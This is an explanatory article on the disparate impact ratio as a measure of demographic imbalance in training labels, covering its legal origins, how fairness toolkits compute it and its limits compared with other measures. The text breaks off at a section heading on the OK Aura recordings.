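# The disparate impact ratio as a measure of demographic imbalance in training data, and the limits of reporting only the most imbalanced pair of groups

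## Where the ratio comes from and how it reached machine learning

The disparate impact ratio (DI) compares how often two groups of people receive a favourable outcome. It is the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates and a value near 0 means one group gets the outcome far less often than the other. In 1978 American enforcement agencies set a threshold for the ratio to help them quickly decide which employers' hiring practices to examine more closely. Computer scientists adopted it in the 2010s to check whether algorithms treat groups alike. Some now calculate it on training data, before a model has been trained.

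### Datasets, labels and groups

Machine learning lets a computer make predictions without anyone writing out the rules. Developers run an algorithm that finds patterns in many past cases. Suppose a firm wants software to screen job applications and has records of 400 earlier applicants. Each record is an example. It contains features, which are what the firm knew about the applicant at the time (schooling, years of experience), and a label, which is the answer the software should learn to give. Here the label is whether the firm invited the applicant to an interview. A dataset in which every example has a label is a labelled dataset.

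Labels can come from sources other than decisions. Paid annotators supply many of them, for instance by reading online comments and marking the abusive ones. Other labels record a later event, such as a borrower failing to repay.

Developers usually split the examples into training, validation and test data. The algorithm uses the training data to adjust the internal numbers of a model (the procedure that takes in features and returns a prediction) until its predictions match the labels fairly well. The developers then compare versions of the model on the validation data and pick one. They leave the test data until the end because a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them, so they need fresh cases to see how it will do on new applicants. But if all three parts come from one random shuffle of the same records, they share whatever was wrong with the firm's old decisions, and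 a good test score means that the model reproduces those decisions well.

Assessing fairness also requires knowing who the people are. An attribute is a characteristic such as sex, age band or accent, and a group is everyone who shares one value of it. Employers' records usually divide sex into two groups, while accent may have dozens. One value of the label is called positive. It is normally the one the person would want, but in machine learning the word only marks the value being counted, which can be unwelcome, as a positive medical test usually is.

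A group's label rate is the share of its examples that have the positive label, and its selection rate is the share of the group that receives the positive decision or prediction. Say that 200 of the firm's 400 applicants were white and it invited 180 of them, a rate of 90%, while it invited 134 of the 200 Black applicants, a rate of 67%. Dividing 67 by 90 gives a DI of 0.74. The two percentages come from Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, which uses them to illustrate the legal rule of thumb. In this dataset, the label rates are the firm's old selection rates. The two kinds of rate can differ once a model starts making its own decisions, or when the labels record something other than a decision.

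### Griggs and the 1978 Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, so an employer could no longer openly turn Black applicants away. The law was less clear on whether an employer could keep using a test that most Black applicants failed. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

Duke Power, which ran a power station in North Carolina, had long confined its Black employees to the lowest-paid department. In 1955 it began to require a high school diploma for work in any other department. On the day the Act took effect in 1965, it added two aptitude tests, which employees without a diploma could take to qualify for a transfer. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had a diploma, against 18% of Black men. The pass mark on the tests was the median score for high school graduates, which 58% of white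 people and 6% of Black people reached. The ratios of the Black rate to the white rate are 0.53 for diplomas and 0.10 for the tests, and gaps that large are obvious without a threshold. The Court held unanimously that an employer may not use requirements that screen out a racial group unless they relate to job performance, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, as the human-resources association SHRM recounts in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

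*Griggs* did not specify how large a gap has to be before an employer must justify its practice. Several federal agencies enforced the law, and at first each had its own guidelines on hiring tests. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a practice has adverse impact if it selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate. The agencies would treat such a practice as discriminatory unless the employer validated it, which meant showing by the professional standards of industrial psychology that it measured something the job required. Employers did not have to validate practices that had no adverse impact, so the threshold for adverse impact determined which employers faced a complex and costly validation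 process.

The four-fifths rule comes from Section 4D. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths, or 80%, of "the rate for the group with the highest rate", and generally do not if it is greater.

Each group is therefore compared with the group that has the highest selection rate, which need not be the largest group, white applicants, or men. The procedure in the agencies' official questions and answers, which appear in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, is to calculate every group's selection rate, divide each of the others by the highest, and check whether any result falls below 80%. In their worked example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants.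 The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants.

This procedure gives a ratio for every group. The smallest, 0.75 here, is the DI of the most imbalanced pair, the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Reporting only that number would not show that Hispanic applicants are exactly at the threshold.

Employers also apply the procedure to one attribute at a time. They compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another, but have no obligation to compare, for example, Black women with white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral and objective selection procedure with no adverse impact by sex or by race and ethnicity is unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. They added that the apparent exclusion of such a subgroup may still suggest discrimination.

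The EEOC questions and answers contain two safeguards for very small groups. First, employers need to make the calculation for hiring only where a group makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or more than 2% of the applicants, although they must keep records for every group. Second, where a single different hire would reverse the disadvantage, the agencies generally thought it wrong to demand a validity study or start enforcement, unless the lower rate persisted long enough to form a pattern. In the example given, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for a ratio of 0.75. Had it hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. The effect of chance on small numbers was therefore already familiar in 1978, though it is larger when there are many groups to compare.

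### A rule of thumb

The agencies stated in the EEOC questions and answers that the four-fifths rule is "not intended as a legal definition" and is meant to keep enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies. They also said the rule does not mean that the government would tolerate up to 20% discrimination, because unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the difference in rates. They explained that they had not relied on tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a difference, because such tests often fail to confirm even a large real difference when an employer selects few people. They wanted a rule that was practical and easy to administer. These reasons support the rule as a convenient tool, but they do not justify treating 0.8 as the boundary between harmful and harmless ratios.

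The exceptions run in both directions. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94 and the rule does not indicate adverse impact. The agencies would still have found it, because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the national figures are large enough to rule out chance. In the other direction, an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but the agencies would not have found adverse impact because four hires are too few to judge by.

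Section 4D of the EEOC text also accounts for how applicants came to apply. A low ratio can be excused if a recruiting drive brought in minority or female candidates who differ from the usual ones. An employer with a reputation for turning a group away may discourage its members from applying, in which case an acceptable ratio is no defence. Both points apply to datasets, since the ratio contains no information about how people came to be in the pool.

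Courts have given the number even less weight. Raghavan and Kim describe up to three steps in a disparate impact case. The plaintiff must first make a prima facie case, usually with statistics showing that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same needs. A ratio of selection rates is relevant only to the first step, and even there judges generally prefer significance tests, sometimes also considering separately whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice. The Supreme Court remarked in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the four-fifths rule had given courts no more than a rule of thumb.

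Raghavan and Kim therefore call a ratio below four-fifths "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a finding of disparate impact. It is not sufficient because the sample may be small or the employer may have a good justification, and it is not necessary because plaintiffs can establish a case with a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically significant. The 0.74 in their example would draw an agency's attention, and the legal argument would start from there. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), which covers selection software, the EEOC repeated that the four-fifths rule is not always appropriate and does not replace a test of significance.

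Federal policy has since turned against the doctrine. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and on June 9, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

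### From past decisions to training data

The ratio had lost much of its importance in enforcement well before computer scientists took an interest in it. Raghavan and Kim date the decline to the years after the 1970s, when the federal government did less to combat systemic discrimination. Researchers who worried that predictive models might discriminate later looked to the law for a definition of fairness, and the four-fifths rule appealed to them because it was a formula.

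*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler, Moeller and colleagues, 2015) is an early and influential use of the ratio in machine learning. It opens with *Griggs* and acknowledges that disparate impact is not illegal by itself, since an employer may plead business necessity. Its first definition applies the "80% rule" to a dataset and the outcomes recorded in it. The definition keeps the Guidelines' threshold but omits their exceptions for small numbers. It also calls the ratio "disparate impact", which is the name of the whole legal doctrine. As a result, much of the computing literature now uses the term for the ratio, which a court would treat as one possible piece of evidence at the first step of a case.

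Feldman and colleagues went beyond measuring disparate impact and posed two problems. The certification problem is to guarantee, from the dataset alone, that no classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) trained on its features could have disparate impact, whichever algorithm a developer uses and even if the developer sets it to predict an outcome other than the recorded one. A classifier that sees only the features can sort people by group only if the features reveal the group, as schooling and postcode together might reveal race. Their test therefore measures how well the features predict the group. The removal problem is to alter a dataset until it passes this test, and they seek a solution that changes the features but leaves the group and the recorded outcome as they were.

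The certificate has little to do with the ratio of the labels. A dataset with equal label rates could still fail, because its features would allow a classifier for some other outcome to separate the groups. The paper nevertheless established the habit of describing a dataset as having disparate impact. The agencies had calculated the ratio on decisions that an employer had already made about real applicants, whereas Feldman and colleagues assessed disparate impact in data that someone might later use to build a decision-maker.

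Most of the work that followed applies the ratio to a model's predictions. Raghavan and Kim describe the usual approach as training the algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths, instead of simply the most accurate model. Vendors of hiring software often use a more manual process, in which they train a model, compare selection rates across groups, remove the features that contribute most to any large difference, and retrain until the model passes. Some vendors cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance, and some auditors have adopted it because there is no established standard.

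Raghavan and Kim object that this changes the rule's function. A court or agency looks back at a practice to determine whether it has excluded people. A developer who builds the ratio into the training process makes it a target, and can meet it without finding out why the groups differed. The firm may even have a motive not to look further, since a plaintiff will find it hard to start a case against a model that passes the expected test. Raghavan and Kim would rather have developers use information they have during development that courts often lack, such as how accurate the model is for each group.

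Calculating the ratio on training labels applies it a step earlier, before the model has rejected anyone. With the screening firm's records, 0.74 describes both how the firm treated its past applicants and the labels an algorithm will be given as correct, so the legal and computing interpretations still overlap. They stop overlapping if the firm sells the records to a developer in another industry, or if the labels are annotators' opinions about recordings. The ratio is still 0.74, but there is no employer who could justify the difference as a business necessity, and the people in the data may never have applied for anything.

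## How the ratio is calculated on training labels

On the labels of a dataset, the disparate impact ratio is

DI = P(Y=1 | G=d) / P(Y=1 | G=a)

where Y is the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and G is the group. P(Y=1 | G=d) means the probability that an example has the positive label, given that it comes from group d. In a dataset that is just group d's label rate. The letters d and a stand for "disadvantaged" and "advantaged". Those words do not fit every dataset, and it is safer to read them as the group with the lower label rate and the group with the higher one.

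Four counts are enough to calculate the ratio. For the hiring firm with records of 400 applicants, they are the invitations and rejections in each group:

| | Invited (Y=1) | Not invited (Y=0) | Total | Label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 180 | 20 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Black applicants | 134 | 66 | 200 | 0.67 |
| All | 314 | 86 | 400 | 0.785 |

The DI is 0.67/0.90 = 0.74. Each label rate uses only one row of the table, so the relative sizes of the groups do not affect the DI. If the firm had seen 2,000 white applicants and invited 1,800 of them, the DI would still be 0.74.

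The calculation doesn't use the applicants' features either, so the same labels give the same ratio whether the two groups had similar qualifications or very different ones. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, therefore classes the ratio as an "absolute" measure, meaning one that counts the whole gap between groups as discrimination. The survey recommends sorting people into strata with similar qualifications, then comparing the groups within each stratum. A developer can do this with the ratio or any other measure, provided the strata are not too small.

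### Labels and predictions in fairness software

The formula is the same whether the values of Y are labels or a model's predictions. With predictions, the result is a ratio of selection rates, the quantity that the 1978 Guidelines used. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, has one function for both. If the developer supplies labels and predictions, the function uses only the predictions. If the developer supplies only labels, it returns what the documentation calls the "disparate impact of the original dataset". Both results have the same name, so someone who reads that a system has a disparate impact of 0.74 needs to find out whether the figure describes past decisions or a new model.

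The ratio in a model's predictions can be far from the ratio in the training labels. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained models to predict which borrowers on a lending platform would default. In the records, the lowest-income quarter of borrowers defaulted 1.44 times as often as the highest-income quarter. One model predicted default 1.83 times as often for the low-income group, and another 2.78 times as often.

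AIF360 calls a group's label rate its "base rate", a term that elsewhere means the true frequency of the outcome. The two are equal only if the labels are correct.

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial service that no longer accepts new customers, measures imbalance differently in training labels and in predictions. For labels, AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* subtracts one group's rate of positive labels from the other's, which gives 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23 for the hiring firm. For predictions, Clarify offers both a difference and a ratio, and calls only the ratio "disparate impact" (DI). Users can therefore compare the difference before and after training, but they have no DI for the labels to compare with the DI for the predictions. In the worked example in AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)*, a model grants loans to 60% of middle-aged people and 50% of everyone else. The documentation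 rounds the ratio from 0.83 to 0.8, which hides the fact that it is above a four-fifths threshold.

Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, divides the smallest selection rate of any group by the largest and calls the result the demographic parity ratio. Fairlearn computes the ratio from predictions, so a developer who wants it for a dataset has to pass the labels instead. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* notes that some people use "disparate impact" to mean demographic parity, the condition that a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group. That is a third meaning of the phrase, besides the legal doctrine and the ratio.

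### Which group goes on top

A DI of 0.5 and a DI of 2 can describe the same data, because swapping the groups inverts the ratio. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) puts the unprivileged group's rate in the numerator, so the ratio can take any value from 0 upwards, and a value above 1 means that the unprivileged group has the higher rate. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) divides the lower rate by the higher, so the ratio never exceeds 1 and nobody has to decide in advance which group is privileged. AIF360 lets the user choose the privileged group and by default uses the group coded 1.

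If the order of the two groups is fixed in advance, the ratio shows which group has the positive label less often, but checking only one threshold can mislead. A developer who checks only that the ratio is at least 0.8 would accept a ratio of 2, even though one group has the positive label half as often as the other. The developer also has to check that the ratio is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. Dividing the lower rate by the higher requires only the 0.8 limit, but the result doesn't show which group has the lower rate, so anyone who reports it should name the two groups.

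The scale is also not symmetric around 1, the value for equality. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 represent the same degree of inequality, but 0.5 is half a unit from 1 and 2 is a whole unit away. If two datasets have these ratios, their mean is 1.25, which suggests a tilt towards one group where there is none overall. Taking logarithms corrects this, since the natural logarithms of 0.5 and 2 are −0.69 and +0.69.

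The ratio is undefined when the group in the denominator has no positive labels. By default, AIF360 then issues a warning and returns 0. But 0 is also the correct ratio in the opposite situation, when only the group in the numerator has no positive labels. If neither group has any, the default result is still 0, the value for the greatest possible inequality, even though the two rates are equal. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) defines this last case as perfect equality, which seems more sensible. It comes up in practice when a label is rare and a group is small.

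### Which label counts as positive

Suppose a lender approved 90% of applications from one group and 80% from another. The DI is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, well above four-fifths. The lender refused 10% and 20%, and the ratio of those rates is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, far below four-fifths. The second group was almost nine-tenths as likely as the first to be approved, but twice as likely to be refused.

The ratio is lower, and so looks worse, when it is calculated on the rarer label, judged by the average of the two groups' rates. If l is the lower rate of positive labels and h is the higher, the ratio is l/h for positive labels and (1−h)/(1−l) for negative labels. Cross-multiplying shows that the second is smaller exactly when l + h is greater than 1, which means that positive labels average more than half across the two groups.

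When an employer rejected people with arrest records, the ratio was 0.94 for those who passed but 0.4 for those who failed.

Comparing error rates instead of success rates can reverse a ranking. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compares five face recognition algorithms using published results for women and men. On Asian faces, the first algorithm is right for 65.0% of women and 79.8% of men, and the fifth for 90.0% and 96.8%. Dividing the women's error rate by the men's, as the paper does, gives 1.73 for the first algorithm and 3.11 for the fifth, which makes the first the fairest of the five and the fifth the second least fair. Dividing the success rates instead gives 0.81 for the first and 0.93 for the fifth, which makes the first the least fair and the fifth the fairest. The fifth algorithm makes far fewer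 mistakes on both women and men, but a larger proportion of its mistakes are on women.

Software often presets which label counts as favourable. AIF360 uses the value 1 unless the user changes it. Loan datasets often use 1 to mean that the borrower defaulted, so a user who keeps the preset will measure how evenly the dataset distributes bad outcomes. Narla interprets the ratio separately for each dataset. In law school data, where the positive label means passing the bar exam, a ratio below 0.8 is bad for minority students. In lending data, where the positive label means defaulting, a ratio above 1 is bad for low-income borrowers.

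### How common the label is

Raghavan and Kim compare two employers. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. The other hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81. Only the first ratio falls below four-fifths. Yet out of every 1,000 Black applicants, the first employer hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity, though they do not say that the four-fifths rule gives the wrong result for either employer, which would depend on the job and the selection procedure.

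An identity in Yeh and colleagues explains the result:

1 − DI = (difference between the two rates) / (higher rate)

Subtracting the ratio from one gives the difference between the two groups' rates as a fraction of the higher rate. A threshold of four-fifths therefore allows a difference of up to one-fifth of the higher rate, which is 18 percentage points when that rate is 90% and 0.4 points when it is 2%.

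The odds ratio is one of two other measures meant to address this problem. A group's odds of an invitation are the number of people invited divided by the number not invited. For the hiring firm, the odds are 180/20 = 9 for white applicants and 134/66 = 2.03 for Black applicants, so the odds ratio is 2.03/9 = 0.23. Swapping the labels inverts each group's odds, so dividing the smaller odds by the larger again gives 0.23. The odds ratio equals the product of the two DIs, 0.74 for positive labels and 0.30 for negative labels. Its drawback is that people tend to misread 0.23 as meaning that Black applicants were about a quarter as likely to be invited, when they were about three-quarters as likely.

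Žliobaitė proposed the normalised difference, which divides the difference in rates by the largest difference possible given the number of positive labels. The firm rejected 86 people. If all 86 had been Black, the rates would have been 1.00 and 114/200 = 0.57, a difference of 0.43. The actual difference was 0.23, so the normalised difference is 0.23/0.43 = 0.53. The maximum is the smaller of P(Y=1)/P(G=a) and P(Y=0)/P(G=d), so unlike the other measures, this one depends on the sizes of the groups.

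The next table compares the measures for the hiring firm, the lender and Raghavan and Kim's two employers, assuming equal group sizes. Equality is 1 for the three ratios and 0 for the two differences.

| Label rates | DI | DI of negative labels | Odds ratio | Difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
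| 0.90 and 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 and 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same DI but otherwise have little in common. The DI is also the only measure in the table by which the employer with rates of 2% and 1.5% looks more unequal than the one with rates of 90% and 73%.

### Ratios or differences

Žliobaitė tested several measures on artificial data in which the amount of discrimination was known. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random group membership, so it started with no discrimination. The simulation then took a chosen share of the people, say 10%, and reassigned their groups so that, among them, everyone in the favoured group scored above everyone in the protected group. That share was the true level of discrimination. People with scores above a cut-off then received the positive label.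 Žliobaitė varied the cut-off and the group sizes, averaged the results for each setting over 100 runs, and checked whether each measure recovered the true level.

The normalised difference matched the true level of discrimination. The plain difference was too small in some unbalanced datasets, and the DI and the odds ratio depended heavily on how common the positive label was. For example, if the protected group is 90% of the people, the true level of discrimination is 10%, and a tenth of all labels are positive, the expected positive-label rates are 19% for the unprotected group and 9% for the protected group, so the DI is 0.47. If nine-tenths of the labels are positive instead, the rates are 91% and 90%, and the DI is 0.99. The normalised difference is 0.10 in both cases. Žliobaitė advised against ratios because they are hard to interpret and "may easily be misleading", and recommended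 the normalised difference, or the plain difference if the groups and labels are fairly balanced.

This is good evidence that DIs are not comparable between a dataset where positive labels are rare and one where they are common. It is weaker evidence for the normalised difference, which was almost certain to do well. The simulation gives a set share of the data the largest possible gap and the rest no gap, so the overall gap is that share of the maximum, which is what the normalised difference calculates. Other kinds of discrimination would favour other measures. Suppose a clerk throws away one in five of the otherwise successful applications from one group. The DI recovers this discrimination, because it is 0.8 whether the employer accepts 2% of applicants or 90%. The difference in acceptance rates is 0.4 percentage points in the first case and 18 in the second.

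Some measures other than ratios are also sensitive to the balance of labels. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) examines six popular measures for comparing a model's treatment of groups and finds that some are much more sensitive than others.

Yeh and colleagues favor ratios. They asked five sets of authors who had used one of the two approaches in training why they had chosen it. All five had used the difference because earlier papers did. The main argument for ratios follows from the identity above. Since no rate can exceed 1, dividing the difference by the higher rate never makes it smaller, so a DI of at least 0.8 guarantees a difference of at most 0.2. A small difference does not guarantee a high DI, because rates of 0.1 and 0 differ by only 0.1 but have a DI of 0. Their example is a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of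 white people as likely to reoffend. The difference of 0.01 looks negligible, but the error is twice as common for Black people.

How much the choice between the difference and the ratio matters depends on the range of the rates. If both rates lie between 0.4 and 0.7, a difference of 0.1 gives a DI between 0.80 and 0.86, and either measure will do. If they lie between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference gives a DI anywhere from 0.09 to 0.76. Yeh and colleagues also generated 1.5 million simple models with random settings for each combination of dataset and fairness definition. When they left the group out of the features, the differences in error rates between groups were mostly small, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. A model might then meet a limit on the difference without anyone having made it fairer. They conclude that researchers should use the ratio unless the application gives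 a reason not to, and that those who use the difference should report both.

The experiments concern models' error rates and accuracy, but the algebra also holds for label rates. The guarantee covers only the label being counted. For example, approval rates of 100% and 90% give a DI of 0.9, even though every refusal went to one group.

Ratios are also unstable when both rates are tiny, because small shifts in the rates can change the ratio a great deal, as *Beyond Internal Data* notes. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because they show disproportionate harm in rare events and do not change when all the rates rise or fall in proportion, but sets a floor by dividing by a small value c whenever the denominator is below c. With c = 0.05 and error rates of 0.4% and 0.1%, the plain ratio is 4, but the ratio with the floor is 0.004/0.05 = 0.08, which correctly suggests that there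 is little to worry about if errors this rare are harmless. With rates of 50% and 0.1%, the ratio with the floor is 10, so a serious gap still shows. The drawbacks are that a value of 1 no longer means equality when the denominator is below c, and that somebody has to choose c.

In practice, a change can bring the ratio between two groups closer to 1 while widening the difference in rates across groups. Narla adjusted a model that predicts defaults on agricultural loans so that it would flag different types of business at more equal rates. The ratio between partnerships and corporations improved from 0.65 to 1.04, but the difference between the most and least flagged types of business more than tripled, from 0.009 to 0.031, because the model now predicted default for 16% to 19% of borrowers instead of about 2%. On consumer loans, the same kind of adjustment brought the ratio between low-income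 and high-income borrowers from 2.78 to 0.97 by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the real rate. Neither a ratio nor a difference between groups would reveal this overprediction.

For a dataset, the simplest remedy is to publish the label rates themselves. Readers can use the two groups' rates to calculate the DI, the difference and the odds ratio for either label, and can calculate the normalised difference if they also have the group sizes. The DI alone is not enough to calculate any of the other three measures.

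### Outcomes with a better and a worse value

All of these measures can be calculated for any two-valued label, including whether a photograph was taken indoors. Žliobaitė argues that the result can only concern discrimination if the outcome is polar, meaning that one value is better than the other for the person concerned, because otherwise nobody has been treated worse. For example, getting a loan is better than not getting one, and an interest rate of 3% is better than 5%.

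A loan decision easily meets the condition. If 90% of one group and 80% of another were approved, the second group did worse, whether one counts approvals or refusals. Polarity therefore determines which group is worse off, but not by how much, because the DI is 0.89 when calculated from approvals and 0.5 when calculated from refusals.

The favorable outcome is harder to identify when the label is a medical diagnosis. Suppose the label is 1 if a doctor diagnosed diabetes, and the label rate is 12% in one group and 6% in another. If the first group's rate is higher because more of its members have diabetes, that group seems worse off. But if the disease is equally common in both groups, the health system has failed the second group, because fewer of its members with diabetes have been diagnosed and can begin treatment. A correct diagnosis is better for everyone, but the label rate does not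 measure correctness. The DI is 0.5 in either case, so identifying the disadvantaged group requires outside information about how common the disease really is in each group.

For some labels, neither value is better for the person concerned. A wake-up word is a phrase that activates a voice assistant, and developers train the detector on recordings labelled 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is not. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses such a dataset for "OK Aura", which activates an assistant made by the telecoms company Telefónica. The paper defines the DI on this label with the standard formula, including an "advantaged" and a "disadvantaged" group of speakers. But a speaker gains nothing from having said "OK Aura" in a recording instead of some other sentence. Speakers care whether the finished device responds when they call it and stays quiet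 when they do not, and the label does not record that.

The label rates in such a dataset depend largely on how the company organised the recordings. According to *Speech Enhancement for Wake-Up-Word detection in Voice Assistants* (2021), Telefónica first collected about 4,300 clips of the phrase "OK Aura" from 360 speakers. It then ran a second round that also included negative clips, many with words that sound like the phrase. If speakers with one accent had taken part mainly in the first round and speakers with another in the second, their label rates would differ widely even though no one had treated either group badly.

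The group with the higher label rate arguably still has an advantage, because the detector gets more practice at recognising the phrase in voices like theirs. But the same group would supply fewer examples of ordinary speech, which might make the device more likely to wake by mistake when they talk. Which effect is larger depends on training and can't be determined from the formula.

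## Unequal label rates and unequal group sizes: the case of a voice-assistant dataset

A group can have few positive examples in a dataset because it has few examples of any kind, or because only a small proportion of its examples are positive. The DI measures only the second imbalance. The share ratio measures the first by dividing the number of examples from one group by the number from the other, whatever their labels.

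The two are linked, because the number of positive examples in a group is the group's size multiplied by its label rate. Dividing one group's positives by the other's therefore gives

ratio of positive counts = share ratio × DI

as long as the same group is on top in all three ratios. Suppose two companies record people to train a wake-up-word detector, and a clip is positive if the speaker says the wake-up phrase:

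| | Positive clips, men | Positive clips, women | Share ratio | DI | Ratio of positive counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 200 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second company | 300 of 600 | 150 of 600 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first company has few clips of women, but the phrase appears in the same share of women's clips as men's. The second has equal numbers of clips of women and men, but the phrase appears in half as many of the women's clips.

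The companies need different remedies. The first could record 800 more clips of women, half of them with the phrase. Its DI would be 1 before and after, so a team that tracked only the DI would miss both the imbalance and the improvement. The second could record 300 more clips of women saying the phrase. That would raise the women's label rate to 450/900 and the DI to 1, but women would then have 900 clips and men 600. To correct the DI while keeping the groups the same size, the company would have to replace 150 of the women's negative clips with positive ones.

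Counting only the positive clips doesn't work either. Suppose a third company has 300 positives among 600 clips of men and 300 among 1,200 clips of women. The counts are equal because the share ratio of 2 and the DI of 0.5 cancel out.

The DI and the ratio of positive counts are easy to confuse when described in words. The DI is the share of women's clips that are positive, P(Y=1 | G=women), divided by the same share for men. The ratio of positive counts is the share of positive clips that come from women, P(G=women | Y=1), divided by the share that come from men. For the first company, the DI is 1 and the ratio of positive counts is 0.2.

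### Representational and stereotypical bias

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, call unequal group sizes representational bias and an association between group and label stereotypical bias. Representational bias doesn't depend on labels, so an unlabelled dataset can have it. They study facial expression recognition, in which software sorts photographs of faces by emotion, and a common stereotypical bias there is a surplus of women among the happy faces. The definition of stereotypical bias covers any association between group and label, even one that results from the order in which a company happened to record people rather than from social prejudice.

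The two kinds of bias need different measures. One measure of representation, borrowed from ecology, is the effective number of groups, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share of the examples. It is 2 for the second company, whose two groups are equal in size, and 1.57 for the first. A common measure of association is Cramér's V, which compares the number of examples in each combination of group and label with the number expected if group and label were unrelated. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and is 0 for the first company and 0.26 for the second. The DI also measures association, but only for two groups and one label at a time.

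Both patterns can occur in one real dataset. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, examined 282,853 training photographs from AffectNet, a collection that its makers gathered through internet searches. AffectNet does not record who the people are, so the researchers used another model to estimate each person's apparent gender and race. Their counts give these ratios for the label "angry":

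| Groups compared | Photographs | Labelled angry | Share ratio | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 142,931 and 139,922 | 4.9% and 12.7% | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| Black and white people | 20,506 and 192,528 | 8.80% and 8.82% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Someone who looked only at group sizes would worry about race and not gender, and someone who looked only at the DI for these pairs would do the opposite. (Other racial groups do differ on this label, which applies to 4.1% of the East Asian faces and 11.2% of the Middle Eastern ones.)

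Experimenters can also produce either bias without the other. *Less can be more* (2024) describes 88 training datasets with different amounts of each. Changing only the group sizes raised representational bias to its maximum while Cramér's V stayed at 0. In one of the datasets that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use to illustrate their method, white people have 3,158 photographs and each of four other groups has 2,933, so the share ratio is 0.93. All 680 angry faces are white, so the DI for "angry" is 0.

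Equalising group sizes therefore need not equalise label rates. *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (Ghodsi and Ntoutsi, 2023) uses US census records in which the positive label is an income above $50,000. Its method enlarges each state's minority groups by adding records of real people from states with similar data. In Colorado, this raised the Black share of the records from 2.6% to 26.1%, but the DI between Black and white people fell from 0.61 to 0.49. The method balances group sizes without taking income into account.

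For comparison, they also discarded people at random until every group was as small as the smallest. In Montana, where only about 20 of the 5,547 people were Black, this left three equal groups of about 20 people each. The DI relative to white people went from 0.62 to 1.27 for Black people and from 0.63 to 0.57 for everyone else. Random discarding leaves a group's label rate unchanged on average, so changes this large are mostly due to which people happened to remain.

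AWS's documentation page *Pre-training Bias Metrics* makes the same distinction in different terms. The first of SageMaker Clarify's measures for training data compares group sizes "but not outcomes", and the rest compare labels. Clarify calls the first measure *Class Imbalance (CI)*, which is confusing because "class imbalance" in machine learning usually means that one label is much more common than another.

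### The OK Aura recordings

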